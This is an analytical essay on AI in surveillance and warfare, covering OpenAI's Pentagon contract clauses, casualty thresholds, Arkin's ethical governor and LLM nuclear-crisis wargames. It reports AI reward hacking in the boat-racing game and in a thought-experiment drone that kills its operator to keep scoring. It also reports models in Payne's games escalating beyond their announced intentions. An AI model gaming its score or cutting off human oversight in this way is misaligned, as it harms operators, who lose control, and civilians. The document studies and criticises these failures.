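OpenAI has tried to rule out domestic surveillance while still accepting "all lawful purposes" as the general rule. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes the relevant clauses. The version announced on 28 February barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. That wording could permit monitoring under any constraint, however slight. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the initial deal was "opportunistic and sloppy", and on 2 March the company announced two additions:

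- Consistent with applicable laws, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans.
- The Department understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, including through buying or using commercially acquired personal data.

The second addition is an improvement because it names the kind of data in Amodei's example. However, EFF, a digital rights group, objects to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". For years the government has maintained that it collects Americans' messages only incidentally, while targeting foreigners. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1 per cent of them were Americans, the military acquired location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them.

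Laperruque also sees a problem with the word "surveillance", which the government has long taken to mean collecting data, not searching it afterwards. Suppose an officer buys phone location data to find smugglers near the border, and later asks a model which of the phones were also at a protest. The purchase wasn't aimed at protesters, and under the government's definition the search isn't surveillance. OpenAI could answer that the clause also covers the "use" of purchased data, and that a search for protesters is deliberate in any ordinary sense. This seems the more natural reading, but a government lawyer could still argue for the narrower one.

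The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" may be the biggest weakness. If it means that the clause prohibits only what the law already prohibits, the additions do not close the gap Amodei described. A clearer clause would forbid anyone from using the system to search or combine bulk data about Americans without a court order, regardless of why the data was collected.

Besides the contract's wording, OpenAI relies on running the models on its own cloud with its own safety software and on involving security-cleared staff. It also says it could end the contract if the Department broke it. The Department agreed that the NSA and the Department's other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement. Laperruque considers that restriction meaningful, but asks what would stop those agencies from getting another part of the Department to run searches for them. OpenAI has released only extracts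 from the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether another clause would prevent this.

### Whether bulk collection works

An agency can't get a warrant to watch somebody it hasn't identified. If it discovers a bomber today, records of last year's calls may lead it to an accomplice nobody had suspected. This is the best argument for collecting data on many people in advance, and official reviews have tested it with different results.

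The most favourable review is Britain's *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (Anderson, 2016). Anderson examined about 60 case studies from the intelligence agencies and, with a security-cleared team, questioned some 85 officials. The review found a "proven operational case" for intercepting communications and acquiring records of them in bulk, and for holding large sets of personal data. It found a distinct but unproven case for hacking equipment in bulk. It also found that other methods, where they existed, were often slower, more dangerous or more intrusive. Anderson argued that bulk collection is not mass surveillance, because legal safeguards limit who may look at the data and why.

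Liberty (2021), a British civil-liberties group, replied that Anderson's review had not tested whether the powers were necessary, and that requiring security clearance favoured reviewers with ties to the state. The first criticism is partly unfair, since Anderson's team did ask whether other methods would have achieved the same results. But the agencies chose the 60 case studies, all of them successes, so these can't show how often the powers produced nothing.

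The American oversight board reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the NSA's bulk phone records programme. Medine reported that the board, after classified briefings, could not find "a single instance" in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who wasn't planning an attack. The board found no evidence of deliberate abuse, but it recommended ending the programme, partly because holding everybody's call records shifts power from citizens to the state and may deter people from talking to journalists or campaigning groups.

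Both reviews could be right. They examined different programmes, and Anderson considered whether the powers were useful, while the board also considered whether the benefit justified the loss of privacy. Both reviews also predate current AI, which might find plots in phone records that analysts in 2014 would have missed, but would also reveal much more about everybody else.

Section 702 has a stronger record than the phone programme. Bloomberg Government's *Expiring Spy Law Has Key Role in Trump's Daily Brief, Board Says* (2026) cites the oversight board's finding that Section 702 contributed to 63 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence brief in 2025. That figure measures how much officials use the data rather than how many attacks it prevented, though officials also credit the data with helping to stop attacks and bring hostages home. The board's staff warned in April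 2026 that the FBI might miss threats if it searched for Americans too rarely. By then the board had one member instead of five, after Trump forced out three Democrats, and civil-liberties groups dismissed the report as the work of an ally of the administration.

Much of the argument is about searching the data rather than collecting it. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under a one-year court approval from March. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that once this approval expires, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, so keeping them all would take nearly 1,000 orders a day, which is a strong practical argument for renewal. The warrant rule that civil-liberties groups want is much less demanding, since the FBI reported only 7,413 searches for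 Americans in 2025, or about 20 a day, down from 119,383 in 2022. Goitein (2026) told Congress that the FBI fails to track all its searches, so the true numbers may be higher. But the board's 2023 report found that the FBI had struggled to show that such searches had any unique value in criminal investigations, which makes the case against a warrant rule fairly weak.

By 18 November Congress had not decided whether to renew Section 702 through the annual defence bill or whether to add a warrant rule, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Even with that rule, agencies could search for foreigners' messages without a warrant. OpenAI's added clauses likewise cover only Americans, and Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. An AI system that followed all these limits would give almost no protection to a law-abiding person in Nairobi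 who happened to email a surveillance target.

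## Writing values as rules and numbers

A government may decide that its military software should spare civilians, but the software can't act on that decision until somebody turns it into a formula. The formula's structure matters as well as its numbers, so two officers who both care a great deal about civilians can write formulas that recommend different strikes.

### Three formulas and three strikes

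Suppose a staff has time for only one of three strikes. Analysts have scored the military value of each and estimated how many civilians it would kill. The figures are invented for this example.

| Strike | Military value (V) | Expected civilian deaths (D) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 |
| B | 70 | 4 |
| C | 40 | 0 |

The simplest pattern is a weighted sum. The program chooses the strike with the highest score, where

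score = V − *w* × D

and *w* is the number of points that one civilian death costs. Strike A scores 100 − 20*w*, B scores 70 − 4*w*, and C scores 40 whatever the weight. A therefore wins if *w* is below 1.875, B wins from there up to 7.5, and C wins above that.

A small change in *w* can have a large effect. At 1.8, A beats B by 64 to 62.8. At 1.9, B beats A by 62.4 to 62, so raising the weight by about 6 per cent cuts the expected deaths from 20 to 4. The weight also has meaning only relative to the scale for military value. If *w* is 3, B wins with 58 points against 40 for each of the others. If the analysts then double every military value, perhaps because their commander favours ambitious targets, A wins by 140 to 128 with *w* still at 3.

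Three US Air Force officers, DeWees, Umphres and Tung, suggest in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* (2021) how commanders could work out their own weights. A commander might give 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to losing a fighter jet. Sinking one carrier without loss would then score the same as sinking two and losing two fighters. A commander who strongly prefers one of these results should adjust the points until the scores reflect that preference. Software would list the options and their possible results, and estimate how likely each result is.

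This is a good way to make explicit a trade-off that a commander might otherwise leave vague. But it assumes that the value of two results together is the sum of their separate values, which is often false. If an enemy army can retreat over either of two bridges, destroying one achieves very little, while destroying both may trap the whole army.

The second pattern maximises one thing under a constraint on another:

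maximise V, subject to D ≤ *k*

A cap of five expected deaths (*k* = 5) excludes A, so the program picks B. The number of expected deaths doesn't affect the choice between strikes within the cap. The program would therefore choose a strike worth 71 points with five expected deaths over B, accepting an extra death for a single point. It would reject any strike above the cap regardless of military value, even one worth 10,000 points with six expected deaths.

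A cap on each strike doesn't limit the total either. A hundred strikes like B would each stay within the cap of five deaths and together kill 400 people. Planners can also evade the cap by splitting an attack that would kill eight people into two that would kill four each. A cap on the whole campaign prevents both. If that cap were 100 deaths, the staff could carry out 25 strikes like B, worth 1,750 points, or five like A, worth 500. The cap would therefore also encourage planners to choose strikes that gain more for each death. However, officers may come to see the unused part of the cap as an allowance.

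The third pattern is a strict ranking of goals:

minimise D; if several strikes tie, choose the one with the highest V

This ordering picks C. Mathematicians call it lexicographic because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. Putting military value first and deaths second would pick A.

Under a strict ranking, military value would hardly ever matter, because almost any use of explosives carries some risk of killing somebody. If C had even a one in a thousand chance of killing somebody, the program would recommend doing nothing, because that would have fewer expected deaths.

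A designer might try to fix this by treating any difference of one death or less as a tie, but then the program's rankings can form a cycle. Suppose X is worth 40 points with no expected deaths, Y is worth 50 with 0.9, and Z is worth 60 with 1.8. Y beats X and Z beats Y, because in each pair the deaths count as tied and the higher value wins. But X beats Z, because a difference of 1.8 deaths is too large to count as a tie, so every option loses to another and the program has no best one.

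Whether to write a value as a weight or a constraint depends partly on a moral view. A weight is enough for someone who thinks that enough military value can justify any number of deaths. Anyone who thinks that no gain could justify bombing a working hospital needs a constraint, because a weighted sum would favor the bombing if the target were valuable enough.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to program the law of war into a weapon uses constraints first and then searches for the least harmful attack. Arkin and two colleagues built a prototype of the ethical governor around 2009 and tested it on a simulated drone. It works like this:

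1. The drone's control software proposes an attack. For the demonstrations, it proposed attacking every enemy target it recognised, which gave the governor something to stop.
2. The governor gathers evidence. The sensors classify an object, for example as a combatant, with some degree of certainty, and a person has set the minimum certainty before the mission. The software turns the results into simple statements, such as that the target is close to a medical facility.
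3. It checks the prohibitions. Some come from the law of war and stay in permanent memory, where a change needs special "two-key" permission. Others come from the rules of engagement for the mission. If the attack would violate any of them, the governor suppresses it.
4. It checks the obligations. An attack that violates nothing still goes ahead only if the mission's rules require it, for instance because they state that the drone must attack enemy convoys.
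5. A collateral-damage estimator takes the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries each position from which the drone could release it. It discards positions that would violate a prohibition and keeps the one that causes the least "carnage", a total that includes casualties and damaged buildings.
6. It compares the carnage with the importance of the target. If the carnage is too high, it tries the next weapon.
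7. If no weapon qualifies, the governor suppresses the attack and tells the planning software which constraint was responsible. The drone carries on with its mission.

Step 6 represents proportionality as a table. The prototype graded targets from 1 to 5 by military necessity. Level 1 justified no collateral damage, level 2 low damage, levels 3 and 4 medium damage, and level 5 high damage. The designers called these entries hypothetical. Because "high" was the top category, collateral damage had no upper limit for a level 5 target, and whoever graded the targets could remove the limit by assigning that level.

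The estimator starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first one that causes an acceptable amount of carnage. It can therefore choose a bomb that kills a civilian even if a smaller weapon would have killed nobody. The smaller weapon, however, may not work. In the prototype's invented figures, a guided bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and a Hellfire missile only 20 per cent. Firing all four of the drone's Hellfires would raise that to about 59 per cent, if each had an independent chance. The search order therefore builds in a value judgement about whether to accept a lower chance of success to spare a civilian's life.

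#### What the prototype showed

In one demonstration of the governor, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside an area where it was allowed to attack. The governor suppressed the attack because it classed the cemetery as cultural property. In a second demonstration, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a taxi. The governor rejected every release position that would have damaged either building and found one that spared both, though it might have killed the people in the taxi.

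These tests show that the software can apply its rules and report which one stopped it when given correct statements about a scene, but not that a drone could produce such statements about a real scene. The designers described accurate target recognition, with reliable estimates of certainty, as a major assumption. The simulation also supplied the map with the hospital on it, the importance of the targets and the effects of the weapons. Real drones would need another source for all of this information, and the records may be as out of date as those for Minab.

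The requirement in step 4 is one of the design's better features. Arkin and colleagues argue that permission alone is not enough for a machine to kill. The requirement partly answers the worry that autonomous weapons would attack everything the law allows, because the robot leaves a lawful target alone unless its orders require the attack. If they do, it has no discretion to show mercy.

Park's *Ronald C. Arkin* summarises three components that Arkin's 2009 book describes as working alongside the governor. One would shape the robot's options before it selects any, one would tighten its constraints after something goes wrong, and a "responsibility advisor" would identify which human is answerable. In the version that Arkin and colleagues built, an operator has to read every obligation and tick a box to accept it before the mission starts. Anyone who overrides a prohibition must accept responsibility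 for doing so, and the people who write the constraints and translate them into code must accept responsibility for their work. This would help a court identify whom to question, but it is less certain to make operators think about what they are accepting, since most people have agreed to terms without reading them.

### Casualty thresholds

Armies set civilian casualty thresholds without AI. A strike expected to kill more civilians than the threshold either needs higher approval or is forbidden. American officers called their threshold the non-combatant casualty cut-off value.

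Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told Defense Daily how the threshold for bystanders began. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, a Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar getting into a car. A military lawyer in Florida objected that the four people around him might be civilians. Gersten, who ran the Predator operations cell, was sure they were bodyguards, but the general in charge had to let Omar drive away. Some months later, Central Command held a conference to set thresholds in advance. If the threshold was six and there were four bystanders, a commander could fire without further argument. By this account, the threshold began as a way to let commanders strike, although its defenders now value it as a restraint.

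The number was 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and, according to a report Drinkall cites, 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. During much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, though Gersten said that Osama bin Laden would have had a value of 30. Decisions on strikes above the number went to a more senior commander, and sometimes to the defence secretary or the president.

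If the senior commander approves every request, a threshold like this delays strikes but doesn't rule any out. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then the head of Central Command, to ask for a value of 15, and said that Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". Gersten may have asked only when the case was strong, and having to wake a general probably discourages weak requests.

The Pentagon dropped the values from its doctrine in 2018, and a spokesman said it had found them neither effective nor useful. David Deptula, a retired general, argued that a threshold of zero was far stricter than the law and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, saw strong evidence that lower thresholds meant fewer civilian deaths, and thought that having a number made commanders consider people they never meet. Both could be right, because Woods was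 counting the people killed in strikes, while Deptula was also considering those who die because the war lasts longer.

Some critics went further and called the values a war crime. Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, replies that this charge fails because of the mental element required for a conviction under the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty.

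After 2022 the Pentagon relied more on procedure. A new programme called for planners to map where civilians were and analyse the risks in depth before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025 and lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that the reaction to civilian deaths since then may bring part of it back. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) describes how the Pentagon has scrapped a database of records and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Faster assessments would be welcome, but their quality is limited by the records the assistant can consult.

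#### The limits reported in Gaza

The most detailed account of thresholds in a recent war is Kingsley (2024), *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, for which a New York Times team interviewed more than 100 Israeli soldiers and officials. It describes four levels of risk: no civilian deaths, up to five, up to 10 and up to 20. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They sometimes risked five deaths, but rarely 10 or more. On 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked Israel, an order let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when the target was a fighter of the lowest rank. In the invented example above, raising the cap from five to 20 changes the choice from B to A.

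A second order, on 8 October, allowed all strikes together to endanger up to 500 civilians a day, equal to 25 strikes at the per-strike limit. Military officials called the cap a precaution. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, said that officers might read it as a quota they had to reach. The military removed the daily cap two days after imposing it. Senior commanders also approved a few strikes on Hamas leaders that they knew would endanger more than 100 people. In November the military halved the per-strike limit for attacks on low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat.

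In *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, Kingsley reports that Airwars counted 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as the group had recorded in any comparable period anywhere. Israel was also attacking many more targets than before, so the new threshold can't account for the whole increase.

The Israeli magazine +972 had earlier reported, according to Dawn, that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative whom a computer system named Lavender had marked. Common Dreams, citing the same investigation, adds that officers accepted that Lavender was right only 90 per cent of the time. If so, about 10 of every 100 people it marked were the wrong people, and a limit of 20 would have allowed up to 200 bystanders to die around those 10 for no military gain.

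The Israeli military rejects much of this. The IDF told the Guardian that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack. It said that officers assess the military advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually, and that it does not strike when the harm is excessive. It acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said that it had consistently followed the law in an unprecedented war against an enemy that hides among civilians.

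A limit of 20 deaths is compatible with individual assessment because it doesn't oblige anyone to accept that many. How much restraint the assessments added depends on how carefully officers could make them. Seven officials and soldiers told the Times that, early in the war, officers often lacked the time or resources for the most careful methods.

### When the estimates are wrong

Nobody knows how many people a strike will kill until afterwards, so a threshold can apply only to an estimate. The Israeli military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone and Wi-Fi signals to judge what share of residents had left each one. For a simple estimate, officers often assumed that the same share had left the target building.

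Suppose 40 people lived in a building before the war and phone activity in the sector has fallen by three-quarters. The estimate is 10 people, well under a limit of 20. But power cuts may explain part of the fall. If only half the residents have left, 20 are inside, and if two displaced families of 10 have moved in with them, there are 40. Kingsley reports that senior American officers warned their Israeli counterparts about the model, and that three Israeli officers said it ignored how people cluster together in wartime. Estimates also go out of date. One strike aimed at a money changer killed two women, and he wasn't there. Officers had last checked his location seven hours earlier.

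Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. But even unbiased estimates can lead to mistakes when software searches through many of them. Suppose that every strike on a long list would really kill five civilians, and that the estimates are equally likely to be 2, 5 or 8, so they are right on average. If the cap is four civilian deaths per strike, the program will approve only the strikes with an estimate of 2, and all of them will break the cap. With just 10 strikes to choose from, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one has an estimate of 2. The more strikes a program searches for low estimates, the more of these mistakes it will find.

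An average can also obscure a small chance of many deaths. Strike B could be certain to kill four people, or it could have a 95 per cent chance of killing nobody and a 5 per cent chance of killing 80. Both versions have four expected deaths, so all three formulas treat them alike. A designer who wants to avoid the second version needs a separate constraint, such as keeping the chance of killing more than five people below 1 per cent.

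A similarly unlikely disaster happened in west Mosul on 17 March 2017. An American bomb aimed at two snipers set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike didn't know about the explosives or the civilians. Even a low threshold might well have allowed the strike, because it would have applied only to what the general knew.

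An army can correct its estimates of civilian harm only if it compares them with what happened. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter, told Defense Daily that he had not seen the Pentagon do this in more than 20 years. He also said that planners had used old census figures for Iraq in 2003. A Pentagon spokesman said it was generally impractical to produce statistics on how well a single tool prevents civilian deaths. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and said that predicted and actual harm differ.

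Lewis has the better argument, because even a crude correction can help. If strikes estimated to kill four people on average actually kill eight, planners can double their estimates or halve the cap. But this correction requires someone to count the dead, and eleven Israeli officers told the Times that their military rarely tried. The Pentagon has acknowledged 153 civilian deaths in 2025, excluding those from its strikes on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, finds that dozens of other victims from that year are still missing from the Pentagon's accounts.

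### Scoring the wrong thing

Counting deaths accurately doesn't help if deaths are the wrong thing to count. In Vietnam, the United States had no front line whose movement could show who was winning, so commanders counted enemy bodies. The theory was that North Vietnam and its allies would give up once they were losing soldiers faster than they could replace them.

A unit could raise its body count by killing more enemy fighters, by killing civilians and reporting them as fighters, or by making numbers up. Officers' careers depended partly on the count, and killing civilians or inventing numbers was much easier than killing enemy fighters. In Operation Speedy Express, which ran from December 1968 to May 1969 in the Mekong Delta, the US Army's 9th Infantry Division reported 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. The Army's own inspector general later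 estimated that 5,000 to 7,000 of the casualties were civilians. In a survey of American generals after the war, 61 per cent said that units had often inflated the count.

A body count is a proxy for progress towards victory, and it failed in two ways. People learned to raise the number without killing more of the enemy, and killing more of the enemy didn't win the war, because the other side was willing to bear enormous losses. Software that ranked operations by expected enemy dead would have no motive to inflate the count for a promotion, but it would still have the second problem. It would also have the first if it learned from the units' reports. Similar pressures exist in newer wars. Five Israeli officers told the Times that commanders encouraged many intelligence officers to propose a certain number of targets each day.

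#### The drone that killed its operator

The most famous military example of a bad proxy is a thought experiment that Colonel Hamilton described at a conference in London in May 2023, in which a drone kills its operator to keep earning points. News reports mistook it for a simulation that the Air Force had run.

The story still shows why such a score is hard to repair. In the earlier example, the drone scored 70 if it obeyed three vetoes and 100 if it cut the radio link. The designers could award the same 10 points for each vetoed site the drone spares. An obedient drone would then also score 100 and gain nothing by cutting the link. But a vetoed target would earn as much as a destroyed one without using a missile, so the drone could gain points by proposing targets that the operator is bound to reject, such as hospitals.

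A constraint works better here. If the drone needs a fresh approval to fire on each target, cutting the link to the operator leaves it unable to fire. It would still gain from making doubtful targets look convincing, so the designers would also have to protect the information the operator sees.

The same failure has occurred in a harmless setting. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for the game's points, which came from hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the boat could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

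In *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill*, Schuller, a US Marine Corps officer writing about the law of war, notes that a machine can follow "do not kill more than five civilians", if it can recognise civilians, but that "do the right thing" gives it no number to follow. Any number that designers substitute is a proxy. Schuller imagines a "Surrender Bot", a robot with a laser that learns how to make enemy soldiers surrender while killing as few as possible. It might learn to shoot weapons out of their hands, or to wound one soldier so badly that the screams persuade the others to give up. Unless someone had forbidden torture, the second method would count as a success, even though nobody had told the robot to use it.

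Designers could forbid each such method, but they would be unlikely to think of them all. They could instead allow the robot only to kill instantly or wait. Schuller objects that this makes the robot predictable and gives up much of the advantage of using AI, and that the robot would probably kill more soldiers than necessary.

### Whether moral judgement fits into rules

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that the trouble goes deeper than badly chosen numbers. Their first argument runs roughly like this:

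1. No list of rules captures moral judgement so completely that someone without moral understanding could apply it correctly in every situation.
2. A machine can only follow rules of that kind.
3. So a machine can't match human moral judgement, and in war its mistakes will kill people.

Park includes similar complaints about Arkin's work from two lawyers. Philip Alston thinks that turning the laws of war into "programmable formulae" is far more problematic than Arkin suggests. Sarah Knuckey points to a decade of heated debate over basic terms, such as what it means for a civilian to take a direct part in hostilities. A programmer who writes a rule about direct participation has to take a side in that debate.

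Schuller replies that disagreement about where to draw a line doesn't prove that no line can be drawn. Nearly every officer would refuse to bomb an orphanage to kill one soldier on its roof, and an army that refused every strike that might kill a civilian would lose. People disagree about the cases between these extremes, but they could still adopt a standard that most of them find reasonable. This answers the complaint that lawyers disagree, but it doesn't fully answer the philosophers, who would expect any agreed standard to go badly wrong in some case that nobody foresaw, like that of the children playing in the abandoned tanks.

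Arkin's reply, that a machine only has to do better than the soldiers it replaces, is much more convincing for some tasks than for others. Schuller's best example is an unmanned submarine that hunts enemy submarines. Very few civilians travel at that depth, and whether an object is an enemy submarine is a factual question that sound and radio signals can help answer. This task requires far less moral judgement than guarding a checkpoint in a city.

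The second premise also looks weaker than it did in 2015, because modern AI learns from examples without anyone writing down the rules it follows. A model that has learned from millions of human descriptions of right and wrong might handle an unforeseen case sensibly, much as people do without being able to state a rule. But it would lack the main attraction of Arkin's design. Arkin and colleagues kept that kind of learning out of the ethical parts of their robot so that people could read the constraints and correct them. It is hard to build one component that has both rules an officer can check and judgement that may extend to new cases.

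DeWees and colleagues want commanders to make every trade-off between lives and military aims, and leave only the options and probabilities to machines. This seems right when there is time. But they also suggest that commanders could enter their values in advance, so that a system can act at machine speed. A commander who does this has to decide what a life is worth in a situation that hasn't happened yet, which Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think no formula can do.

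Their second argument applies even to a machine that never makes a mistake. They imagine a racist who joins a just war because it lets him kill people of an ethnic group he hates. He obeys every rule and attacks only lawful targets. Most people would still think there was something wrong with sending him, because he kills for a terrible reason. A machine has no hatred, so a closer comparison is a soldier who feels nothing about killing, and many people would object to sending him too. If these objections are right, it is better to send soldiers who can act for good reasons, at least when everything else is equal.

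Everything else often isn't equal. If the unfeeling soldier would kill five civilians and his conscientious comrade would kill 10, the families of the five additional victims would hardly prefer the comrade. A missile doesn't act for reasons either, and people judge the officer who fires it. The argument is stronger against a weapon that makes choices no officer has made, but even then it is a reason to prefer human soldiers, not proof that using machines is always wrong.

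Writing values down as numbers leaves a record, which is an advantage whether or not machines have good judgement. Reporters could establish that Israel had raised its limit to 20 because an order stated the figure and officers could confirm it. If the officers had simply become less careful after 7 October, people outside the army would have found it much harder to prove.

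## Values in language models and what tests show

A language model contains no written value for a civilian's life, unlike a military order that includes a casualty threshold. Any preferences the model has are stored in billions of numbers that nobody set by hand, so researchers study them mostly by giving models decisions to make and counting the answers.

### How values get into a model

A model trained only to predict text can continue a general's memoirs as readily as a pacifist's pamphlet. It has learned many people's values, and its output tends to reflect whichever ones fit the text it is continuing.

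Developers narrow this range with further training. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. The developers train a second model to predict these preferences, then adjust the language model until the second model scores its answers highly. If the raters prefer calm, careful answers, the language model becomes calmer and more careful even on subjects the raters never saw. Its tendencies in war probably come largely from this spillover, since few raters are likely to have compared answers about military decisions.

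Some developers also train models on written principles. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic described in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles. A model, rather than a person, then judges which of two answers fits the principles better. Outsiders can read such a list and object to it, which they can't do with thousands of raters' individual choices. But training on a principle only makes a model more likely to follow it, and that would also be true of Microsoft's draft code.

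The system prompt is added after training and is very easy to change. A model whose training discourages mass killing may therefore receive an instruction to win a war, and tests can show whether it follows its training or the instruction when they conflict.

Some early evidence suggests that training on human feedback makes models less likely to escalate. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models each run eight imaginary countries through a 14-day crisis. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, point out that GPT-4-Base, the model that escalated most, was the only one without such training. The evidence rests on that single model, and all five are now obsolete.

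### Matching a model to a chosen person

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tried to choose a model's values deliberately. Its In the Moment programme, which began in 2022, deals with battlefield triage, where a medic with too few supplies must decide whom to treat first, a choice on which experienced medics disagree. DARPA aimed to identify the human attributes behind these disagreements, then build software whose choices match those of a particular person or group. A commander might be more willing to leave a decision to software that decides as a trusted medic would.

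Hu, Ray and colleagues published a version of this in 2024, with 62 triage scenarios and six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert. Suppose two people are injured in a crash that one of them caused. A medic who cares a lot about desert would first treat the person who didn't cause it, while a utilitarian medic would first treat whoever stands to gain more. The researchers found that describing the desired attribute in the prompt could align the choices of open models such as Llama 2 and Mistral with it, without retraining. Combining several answers to the same question improved the results.

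This approach makes disagreement explicit, because somebody has to state which attributes the software should have. But it measures how closely a model matches its target, and the target may be bad. A model could match a medic who always treats wounded enemies last, although the law of war allows only medical reasons for treating one patient before another, so the method would need that rule as a constraint. It is also unclear how well results from triage apply to targeting. If a few sentences can make a model more cautious with patients, someone could probably use the same technique to make it less cautious about bombing.

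### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In the most widely discussed recent test, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played against each other in a simulated nuclear crisis. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities.

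In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. The exception was GPT-5.2 against itself, where neither side went further in 40 turns than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the rival. The mildest option that models chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of their moves.

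The 95 per cent figure covers every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, and two of the higher-ranked actions are only threats to destroy cities. A game could therefore count as nuclear use without anybody firing a nuclear weapon.

#### What the models had to pursue

The rules make the lack of concessions less surprising. After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had chosen the more violent action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points won the game. A side that conceded therefore lost territory unless its rival conceded more.

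The stories in the prompts also discouraged concessions. In one, allies would defect if the leader backed down. In another, the side that struck first would "likely survive and dominate", and success required "decisive nuclear action". In a third, defeat would mean prison or execution for the leadership. None of the seven stories offered a reward for compromise. A human player who took these instructions seriously might also have conceded little.

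The prompts also described one leader as cautious and worried about his image, and the other as "cunning" and "unpredictable". Gemini was therefore partly following its script when it wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool. Payne replies that each model played both countries and kept the same style in both roles. This is a good reply, because the script can't explain why models given the same stories behaved so differently.

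Claude, for example, threatened the rival's cities in 64 per cent of its games but never launched an all-out nuclear war. When little was at stake, 84 per cent of its announcements matched what it did. In the middle range of escalation, from a demonstration explosion to a limited nuclear strike, 70 per cent of its actions went further than it had announced. A commander who wants an honest adviser might find this mismatch more worrying than the threats, although the game rewarded surprise and nobody had told Claude to be honest with the enemy.

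#### Deadlines

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, it mostly held back and lost all four games against other models. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it won six of eight. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight with one, counting each side of a game against itself separately. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about three times in 1,000.

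In one of the deadline games, two states competed for a mining concession that would go to whichever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", chose a limited nuclear strike, and won the concession.

The deadline may not have caused the change because, as Payne acknowledges, the deadline games also had different stories, including the ones about a first strike and the fall of the regime. A cleaner test would use the same story with and without a deadline. Payne mentions that GPT-5.2 still held back in early rounds of the first-strike story without an enforced deadline, but gives no count.

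If the deadline was the cause, this matters for certifying military models, because a model that seems restrained in a test without time pressure may behave quite differently under a deadline. Payne thinks human feedback may have given GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation rather than a ban on it. In that case the model's restraint is a weight that a large enough loss can outweigh, rather than a constraint. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the training for outsiders to check this.

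#### Accidents

Three of the players' moves ended in all-out nuclear war, but only one was deliberate. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a first-strike game. The other two were GPT-5.2's, and both times the software replaced the move it had chosen with a more extreme one.

Payne built accidents into the games to imitate technical failures and unauthorised acts. Each action at a nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving up by one to three steps, and only the side it happened to knew that it was an accident. At a 10 per cent chance per action, 20 such actions would produce at least one accident 88 per cent of the time. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games.

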